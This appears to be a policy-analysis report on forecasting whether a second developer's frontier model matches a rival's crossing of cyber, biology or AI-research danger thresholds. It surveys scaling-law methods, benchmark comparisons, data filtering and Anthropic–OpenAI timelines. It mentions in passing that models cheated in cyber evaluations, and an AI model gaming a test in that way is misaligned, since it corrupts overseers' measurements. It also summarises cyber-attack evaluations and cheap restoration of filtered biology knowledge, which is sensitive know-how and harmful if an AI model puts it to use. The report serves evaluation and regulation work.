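To measure S, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted averages of the scores, called components, that capture most of the variation between models. Three components captured about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80 percent. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm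 of compute, which explained over 90 percent of its variation.

Combining the two equations gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = (w·a + c) + (w·b) log10(C)

Other developers' results can supply w and c, which are the same for everyone, but not a and b for an untested family. With three capabilities, that leaves six unknown numbers, and knowing C exactly doesn't help determine them. Ruan and colleagues' published data show how much these numbers matter. Each pair of models below used similar compute. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent, and HumanEval tests programming.

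| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, percent | HumanEval, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10^22 | 26 | 12 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 58 | 49 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31 | 12 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 69 | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66 | 38 |

BLOOM used slightly more compute than Qwen1.5-14B but scored barely above chance on MMLU. Part of the gap is due to general progress, since BLOOM is older. Phi-2 owes some of its lead over Pythia-12B to synthetic training data, and its compute figure excludes the compute used to generate that data. Neither explanation would help a forecaster who had seen only the Pythia and BLOOM results predict the scores of Phi-2 and Qwen1.5-14B.

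An established developer's earlier model families are a starting point for predicting its untested model. Meta trained Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B with different recipes, and their MMLU scores are within four points. On programming, Llama 3 8B scores more than eight points higher despite using less compute. If this is typical, B's last family predicts the general ability of its next one fairly well, but any particular skill less well.

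Ruan and colleagues also compared predictions based on compute with predictions based on measured capabilities. They fitted their equations to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on tasks where earlier researchers had described ability as appearing suddenly with scale, such as three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian. The predictions based on measured capabilities were far more accurate. They attributed the difference to model families gaining different amounts of capability from the same amount of compute.

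Testing one model from B's family would show the family's capability at one amount of compute. Testing a second model of a different size would also show how capability changes with compute. This testing is realistic when B has already released a smaller model made with the same recipe, since outsiders can test that model without B's help.

### Prediction intervals

A trigger depends on whether a model is above or below a threshold, so the margin of error can matter more than the forecast. Suppose a model needs 60 percent on some test to cross the danger threshold, and the forecast for B's model is 55 percent. The chance that B's model has crossed is about 2.5 percent if the 95 percent interval runs from 50 to 60, but about 24 percent if it runs from 41 to 69.

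Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate such intervals in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, using 12 benchmarks and 285 models from 170 families. In their statistical model, a language model has four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill level is the sum of a family term and the effects of the number of parameters and training tokens. These effects are the same for every family, so families differ only in their starting levels, whereas Ruan's equations let the slopes differ too. The family terms follow a bell curve.

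The four skills give an expected score μ on each benchmark. The actual score scatters around μ with variance

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where φ is a number estimated for each benchmark. A large φ means that models with the same skills get nearly the same score. To produce an interval, the researchers draw plausible values for all the parameters, draw a family term that fits the scores of the target's tested relatives, and then draw a score. They repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the draws.

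They checked the method on ten or so models left out of the data, such as Llama 3 70B, while keeping smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the actual scores fell inside the intervals. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide, and scores on these two benchmarks don't rise consistently with model size. Zhang and colleagues had found stable boundaries for both benchmarks, which is compatible with this result because a boundary can stay stable while individual models' scores vary widely below it.

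Results from more developers would do little to narrow the intervals. Cai and colleagues tested this indirectly by fixing the parameters and the family terms at their average estimates, treating them as known exactly, and the intervals stayed almost as wide. Most of the width therefore comes from the scatter of scores around μ, which more data would measure better but not reduce. If φ were 50, for instance, a model with an expected score of 55 would have an interval from about 41 to 69 even if the forecaster knew every parameter exactly.

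Narrower intervals would require facts about the target that the statistical model leaves out, such as its data mixture and post-training. When the researchers let φ vary with model size and token count, some intervals narrowed and others widened. They also treated each fine-tuned version as a separate family, because they found the effects of fine-tuning hard to predict. B's post-training would make a forecast uncertain for the same reason.

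All of this assumes that other models from B's family have been tested. If none have, B's family term could lie anywhere on the bell curve, and the interval would have to be wider. Results from another hundred families would establish the shape of the curve, but not B's position on it.

The same paper also tested simpler methods. Predictions from compute alone were off by 14.2 percentage points on average. Adding a separate starting level for each model family cut the error to 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 points for Cai and colleagues' own four-skill method. The paper describes the test families as excluded from the fitting, but nobody can estimate a family's starting level without a result from that family, so the 4.8-point error probably applies only to families with a tested member.

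The contrast is also somewhat exaggerated. On GPQA, the compute-only predictions missed by 23 points. Open models of this size nearly all score between 25 and 45, so guessing 35 every time would have done better. Without GPQA and MuSR, the average error is about 10 points for compute alone and 4 with the family added. Knowing the family made no difference on competition mathematics, but it cut the average error on school mathematics from about 11 points to 5.

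### Scores from the run itself

A few test results from the target model remove much of the guesswork about its family. Ruan and colleagues showed this with GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. They predicted its scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that a model carries out over many steps as an agent. They set aside the top tenth of models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and used the rest to fit the relationship between simple benchmark scores and agent scores. The predictions, which relied heavily on programming ability, were accurate for the models set aside, even though those models beat all the others by more than ten points.

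This method forecasts a model's result on one test from its results on others. It needed GPT-4's scores on the simple benchmarks, so it can't help with a model that has taken no tests. The result also rests on only a handful of models, the top tenth of each list. A larger check supports the method. In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas for other tasks, and by September they had applied them to 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though those for one mathematics task without step-by-step prompting were somewhat off.

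For an unfinished run, the forecaster also has to project forward in time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far ahead such projections work. It used backtests, which predict an existing model's score from models trained with less compute and compare the prediction with the actual score. The target was the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP of training. The predictions came from smaller Pythia models and earlier checkpoints, tested on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems.

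A model's score was its chance p of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. The researchers fitted

−ln(p) = E + K / C^α

with separate values of E, K and α for each k. E is the part of the failure that no amount of compute removes. For one attempt or a hundred, the forecasts became reliable once the data included a checkpoint within about two orders of magnitude of the target, meaning one that had used at least a hundredth of its compute. For 10,000 attempts, the checkpoint had to be within about 1.5 orders, or a thirtieth. With only cheaper models to go on, the errors grew and the fitted parameters jumped around.

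The best forecasts of p, the chance of success in one attempt, were off by about 10 percent of −ln(p). The forecast would then be between 47 and 54 percent for a task the model solves half the time, and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for a task it solves once in a hundred attempts. The relative uncertainty is largest for tasks a model rarely solves. Repeated attempts partly make up for this. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so testers who sample many times can detect an ability that a single attempt would almost always miss.

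A shortcut is to measure the probability the model assigns to a correct worked solution, which is possible even when the model never produces one itself. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the relationship between this probability and the pass rate stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute. But the final forecasts were no more accurate overall, and the formula requires the target model's own probability, so for an unfinished run someone would still have to project it to the end of training.

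The curves also hold only if the training recipe stays the same. With one attempt per problem, the fitted E for the school problems was about 2, which implies that models trained like Pythia would solve at most about 14 percent of them, however much compute they used. Current models solve nearly all of them because of better data and post-training, an improvement no one could have predicted from Pythia's checkpoints.

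These results make testing a checkpoint of B's run look promising. B is halfway through, so the forecast only has to cover a doubling of compute, far less than the hundredfold range in the backtests. Scores from several of B's checkpoints would give its level and slope directly. The slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated implies that doubling the compute takes a model from 50 percent to about 56 percent on MMLU-Pro. If B's checkpoint is far below A's model, the rest of pretraining is unlikely to close the gap. B could test a checkpoint on a sample of 128 questions in a small fraction of the time that training takes, with a standard error of about four points for a model that gets half of them right.

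Post-training is the main gap in this approach, and it matters more for some abilities than others. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and instruction following. A raw checkpoint should therefore give a good idea of how much biology B's model knows, but it would probably understate how well the model can plan an experiment or work through a long task. B could reduce this problem by briefly post-training a copy of the checkpoint before the test.

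Anthropic's difficulty in forecasting its own models is a reason for caution, since it arose over a sixfold increase in scale, well inside the range of the backtests. Unlike school mathematics, tests for dangerous capabilities often have neither clear right answers nor hundreds of easy problems on which weak models show early progress.

### Closed models and rare abilities

Triggers concern the largest closed models, but nearly all the evidence comes from smaller open ones. Pythia-12B used several thousand times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only where the compute ranges of the older and newer models overlapped, so their good results aren't evidence that the curves extend to larger runs. They also fit a boundary to closed frontier models with known compute on GPQA, and found that the S-shaped curve matched a more flexible one. That supports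 the curve's shape, but they didn't use the curve to forecast a later frontier model.

Frontier developers' models might be easier to predict than the full range of models on a public leaderboard. There are few frontier developers, they hire from one another, and they are less likely to release a badly trained model. But they keep their data and reinforcement learning secret, and these are what distinguish one model family from another. Nobody has published a test of how well these methods predict the capabilities of an unreleased model from a leading closed developer.

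The capabilities inferred also depend too much on the choice of benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the capabilities in Ruan's method are largely stand-ins for model size. Principal component analysis fits all the variation in the scores, including errors in the benchmarks, so the resulting capabilities match those particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns's alternative method, in which size influences capabilities, capabilities influence scores, and scores can contain measurement error, predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately.

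Ruan and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. Their forecasts were less accurate for a task that involves transcribing speech sounds, possibly because none of their benchmarks covered that skill. The benchmarks in these studies don't cover laboratory work with pathogens either. A forecast of that ability depends on it rising with general capability, which would have to be tested separately.

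Where the two do rise together, the forecaster still has to estimate the task's own weights and constant. With three capabilities, that means four numbers, which require results from at least four models, and more in practice because scores are noisy. Ruan and colleagues found that about a dozen well-chosen models were enough for a mathematics task. A's crossing is one data point, so to forecast B's result, someone would have to run the same dangerous-capability test on perhaps ten other models, including weaker ones that fail it. Most of these could be open-weight models, which testers can use without a developer's permission. Trials that measure how much a model helps human novices would be slow and expensive to repeat that often, so the forecast would probably have to rely on automated tests.

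## Do dangerous capabilities rise together with general capability?

A forecast of B's general ability helps a regulator only if models with equal general ability are about equally dangerous. This is truer in some domains than in others. Developers' danger thresholds mostly concern cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research.

### Estimating general capability

Researchers often estimate general ability with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, drawing on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The probability that model i solves task j is

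p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit the record of successes and failures, and CAISI rescales θ so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that Opus solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 82 percent of the time.

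The formula gives each model a single number, so it assumes a general factor and can't show that one exists. A model that excelled at chemistry and failed at hacking would get a middling score. CAISI also gives cyber tasks a fifth of the weight, so its general score partly measures cyber ability.

Methods that allow for several factors still find a dominant one, as Ruan and colleagues' principal component analysis did. Ho and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Burnham, in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. One reflected general capability, and the other was nicknamed "Claudiness" because Claude models were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

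A dominant factor can still be of little use for comparing two models of similar size. Kearns considers such factors largely stand-ins for size, and found that the dominant one disappeared from a statistical model that accounted for size separately. Large models beat tiny ones at almost everything, so any two skills look closely linked in a sample that includes both large and tiny models. Suppose general and cyber ability have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, so that general ability explains 81 percent of the variation in cyber ability. If general ability varies only a third as much among frontier models, the same relationship with the same scatter gives a correlation of 0.57, and general ability explains 32 percent of the variation.

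Trends over time clearly show dangerous capabilities rising with general progress, but they also can't show whether two models from the same month are equally dangerous, because the figures combine all developers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks the best model at each date. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, it rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025. Scores on open-ended biology questions went from 40 percent below those of PhD-level experts in 2022 to 60 percent above them.

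### Cyber offence

A developer can make a model better at hacking without meaning to. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but it had not trained the model on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

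Cyber and software skills have also improved at similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks.

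Some pairs of models with similar general scores also have similar cyber scores. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Both scored 32 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking challenges, and they were within three points on both software benchmarks. Two of CAISI's choices weaken this evidence. It estimated DeepSeek's 32 percent from a subset of the challenges, using a method that assumes a single ability, and it chose GPT-5.4 mini for comparison partly because it performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks.

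Other pairs of models score similarly on some tests and differently on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and was within two points of it on both science benchmarks. But Opus solved 46 percent of the hacking challenges, while DeepSeek solved 32 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, Opus scored 60 and DeepSeek 44. A regulator with only the mathematics and science scores would have judged the two models about equally capable.

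CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar pattern for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attacks on the code engine in Chrome | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
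| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

GLM-5.2 is behind on long software tasks in general, not just hacking. The models' scores on PortBench, which involves no hacking, are about as far apart as their scores on the cyber tests. Mathematics scores can't be used to compare the models because all of them are near the maximum. CAISI's dating of the gap also supports the conclusion that hacking is not a particular weakness of GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model, released in June 2026, similar overall to a US model from December 2025 and similar on cyber to one from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind in general and four months behind in cyber.

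B's score on a hard software benchmark is therefore a better guide to its hacking ability than its mathematics score. It is still imperfect, because hacking involves more than one skill. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are within three points of each other on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the hacking challenges. If A was judged to have crossed the threshold because of its result on one of these tests, a regulator should compare B with A on the same test.

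The choice of test matters even more near a threshold, where a moderate difference in skill can determine whether a model ever succeeds. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. It scored 32 percent for partial progress but never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 has therefore crossed a threshold defined by completing the network attack at least once, but falls far short of one defined by running code on the target.

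### Biology and chemistry

CAISI's reports contain much less evidence about how developers compare in biology. The biology benchmark in its GLM-5.2 assessment measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models, which is some evidence about its safeguards but not about its knowledge. The closest available comparison is on the two science benchmarks in the table, which include some biology. The models' scores on these are fairly similar.

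To test this link more directly, researchers train two models with the same compute, remove hazardous material from one model's training data, and compare the results.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biothreat-related words, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token counts equal. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant biology, after removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models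 showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading scores. An observer who knew only compute and general scores therefore couldn't distinguish a filtered model from an unfiltered one that knew far more about biological threats.

Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, where they used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the general tests. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a filter would do to a frontier model. Filters can also fail outright. A version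 that added a second classifier, the most accurate one on the researchers' own test documents, slightly raised the hazardous score.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured in units of compute how much capability a model loses when its training data is filtered. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. The effect grew with scale. A developer can thus match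 its rivals' general efficiency while being thousands of times less efficient in one domain, a far larger gap than any plausible difference in overall efficiency between leading developers.

Specialised biological models follow the same pattern, though unevenly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without a filter that removed viral proteins. They tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, scored by the correlation with laboratory results. Scaling from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The corresponding gains for other proteins were 0.232 and 0.231. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from retroviruses,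 the family that includes HIV. There was almost no loss on the family that includes influenza, so even a filter that removes every viral protein may leave a model's ability on a particular virus intact.

A developer can undo such a filter cheaply if it has the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on viral sequences until they performed as well as the unfiltered ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took at most 24 × 10^18 FLOP, less than half a percent of its pretraining compute, and cost $47 to $79. In a smaller model, the fine-tuning slightly worsened performance on other proteins, but by less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones. Because this training targets a single domain, an observer tracking B's general scores would see almost no change. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were more resistant, withstanding up to 10,000 steps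 of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, though Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50.

Search tools can close the gap without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Two models with different stored knowledge may be about equally useful to someone who can give them the right papers, though that person could also read the papers directly. Filtering should matter more for knowledge that is hard to find or scattered across many sources.

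All these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Frontier models might work out some of the missing facts from general science, which would make filtering less effective. However, Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have said they filter hazardous content, but none has published exactly what it removed or how well this worked. B's filter is therefore another source of uncertainty when inferring the capabilities of B's model from those of A's.

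The evidence on chemistry is even thinner. AISI reports that models passed its expert baseline in biology first and that chemistry is catching up, but part of this gap exists because the chemistry baseline is higher. AISI's experts scored 38 percent on the biology questions and 48 percent on the chemistry questions, so a model that scored 61 percent on both would be, in relative terms, 60 percent above the biology experts but only 27 percent above the chemists.

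### Automated AI research

Of the dangerous capabilities, AI research is probably the most closely tied to general capability, since it draws on coding, mathematics, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks. Anthropic evidently considers a general score relevant to whether a model can work autonomously, because its system card for Mythos Preview includes a general capability index in the autonomy evaluations, alongside task results and a comparison with the company's own research staff. The index is Anthropic's version of the one Epoch AI maintains, with some unpublished benchmarks added. thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's models followed a clear trend on the index until Mythos Preview rose above it.

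No developer has much reason to filter this capability out. Developers could remove machine learning papers from the training data, but a model that can't write and debug complicated code would be hard to sell. By contrast, most customers wouldn't notice if a model lacked knowledge of virology.

Direct comparisons of different developers' models on AI research are scarce. AISI's autonomy tests include simplified AI research tasks, but its trends report shows only the best result so far. Software benchmarks are a substitute, but their results conflict. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench but trails it by 6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems. Neither benchmark requires a model to decide which experiment is worth running. A model's effect on AI research also depends on its developer's chips, code and staff, so identical models could speed up A's research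 and B's by different amounts.

### Token budgets, tools and refusals

Some apparent differences between models come from how they were tested. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows how much test results depend on the number of tokens a model may use on each task. One recent model could reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours when it had 50 million. If A tested with the larger budget and B with the smaller, identical models would appear to differ sixfold in the length of tasks they can complete.

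A low token limit can also hide a real difference between models. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit holds back the stronger model most. None of the models AISI tested could finish the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, capable and incapable models would both have failed. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and the comparison models 1 million weighted tokens per hacking challenge, which may have narrowed the gaps it found. This problem is fairly recent. AISI notes in earlier work that many models used to get stuck early, and extra tokens rarely helped them.

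Token budgets matter most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software benchmarks by about 25 percent, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. So the budget affects comparisons of cyber or AI research ability more than comparisons of biological knowledge.

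A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent over a basic setup. Prompts also affect scores, and CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A model may also score low because it refuses the task. CAISI tested US models with their outer safeguards switched off but left each model's own refusal training in place. Cheating can raise scores, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

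A test can also be too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so its results barely distinguished the two models. On the simulated network attack, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

### Which crossings say most about other models

A crossing in cyber offence is the strongest evidence about other developers' models, provided B's model matches A's on hard software tasks under the same test conditions. Cyber offence depends on abilities that every frontier developer is trying to improve, and comparisons across several developers support this link. Matching scores in mathematics or science would justify much less confidence. A crossing in automated AI research should be about as strong as evidence, because the work requires many of the same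 abilities, but this is mostly an inference from the nature of the work, as there are no comparable tests from several developers.

A crossing in biology is the weakest evidence of what B's current model can do, because B may have filtered its training data in a way that no general score would reveal. The same is probably true of chemistry, though there is less evidence either way. If B confirms that it didn't filter, A's result becomes much more informative, since unfiltered frontier models seem to have similar scientific knowledge. Filtering is little evidence about whether B could soon produce a dangerous model, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also afford to put the missing biology back.

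## How soon did a second developer's model match the first to cross a threshold?

Twice in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic within two months. In biology, OpenAI added stricter safeguards to a model eight weeks after Anthropic did. In cyber offence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack 16 days after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. On harder cyber tests, OpenAI may have taken up to five months to catch up.

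Cases where a second developer matched the first are useful for judging an untested run only if the second developer crossed the threshold independently. Quick matches are better evidence than slow ones, because a developer that had months to study the first model or train on its outputs might not have succeeded without that help.

| Date | Model | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Launched with stricter biology safeguards |
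| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI's first "High" rating in cyber |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | First model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Second model to complete the attack |
| By 21 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Best result so far on the attack |
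| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's first "Critical" rating in cyber |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Google | Beat a Mythos model on one cyber benchmark |

Copying is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT agent matched Opus 4 or why GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. The timing makes this clearest for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio began testing pre-release checkpoints of the model on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had first used Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, but even after the announcement only selected partners had access. OpenAI's summer models, however, came late enough that the company could have learned something from Anthropic's.

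### Biology in 2025

The eight weeks in biology separate two precautionary decisions, and neither company had shown that its model crossed the threshold. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates Anthropic's announcement to 22 May, when the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* dates OpenAI's rating to 17 July. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help novices, which is the standard for the "High" level. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible".

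Both companies prepared for the decision before they had the model it would apply to. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the safeguards in anticipation of future models, after deciding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need them. OpenAI described its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level. The dates of their decisions therefore depend both on what each company's models could do and on when it had safeguards ready and a product to launch.

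Google DeepMind issued its early-warning alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the same period, and Stein-Perlman counted four developers that had made similar concessions by August 2025. Several companies stopped being able to rule out the capability within a few months, which is consistent with their models improving in parallel. But Anthropic's announcement may also have made it easier for others to make similar ones, so the pattern could partly reflect the spread of a policy.

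Direct comparisons are better evidence that leading developers are close in biology. In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models. On tests of expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 was the best or among the few best. On ABC-Bench, one of SecureBio's tests of biology tasks for agents, it did well but did not beat models already on the market. On ABLE, another of these tests, it scored about the same as those models after a correction for its many refusals, which make the result less certain.

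### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tested both models in two ways. The first was a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at the top level, "expert". The second, which AISI calls The Last Ones, was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The model starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between about 20 machines and reach a protected database. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

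Four sets of results appeared in April and May 2026. The first is in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's system card quotes AISI's first figures for GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers the report AISI published soon afterwards. The fourth set, from May, is in AISI's post on the speed of cyber progress.

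| Results | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, full attacks | GPT-5.5, full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April | 73% | not tested | 3 of 10 | not tested |
| OpenAI's system card, 23 April | not given | 66.7% | not given | 1 of 10 |
| AISI on GPT-5.5, around the end of April | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AISI on the speed of progress, May | not given | not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

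On the expert tasks, the two models swapped rank within about two weeks. OpenAI's card ranked GPT-5.5 second among all the models AISI had tested, and AISI's report then ranked it slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would make GPT-5.5's lead in the later report 75 successes to 72, out of 105. OpenAI's card gives a margin of error of 15.9 points for the 66.7 percent score, so a three-point gap in either direction is weak evidence that either model is better.

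The two companies' best models were three points apart, but the gaps within each company were much larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent on the expert tasks and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 percent, which left Anthropic with two current models 20 points apart. When one developer's model crosses a threshold, a rival's best model may be closer to it in capability than the developer's own second-best model is.

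Small differences are even harder to detect from ten attempts at the network attack. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of completed steps captures more information from each attempt, and the two models were also about level there, at around 22 of the 32. The next best model in AISI's first report, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the models can attack small, poorly defended networks from the inside, but not that they can attack well-defended ones.

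Anthropic and OpenAI were also close before April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one open-weight model performed about as well on capture-the-flag tasks as both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The two companies' February models must therefore have been roughly level.

Testers differed on how much GPT-5.5 improved on earlier GPT models. CAISI found that it beat them on hacking challenges and finding vulnerabilities, but its experts, who also probed the model by hand, noticed only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. The security company Irregular saw a larger change on CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 9 percent.

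### Two checkpoints of one model

AISI's early results for Mythos Preview came from a checkpoint that Anthropic later replaced. The newer checkpoint did better on the network attack and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, and AISI reported no such success for GPT-5.5. The older Mythos checkpoint had failed, getting stuck in the ordinary office systems that lead to the industrial ones.

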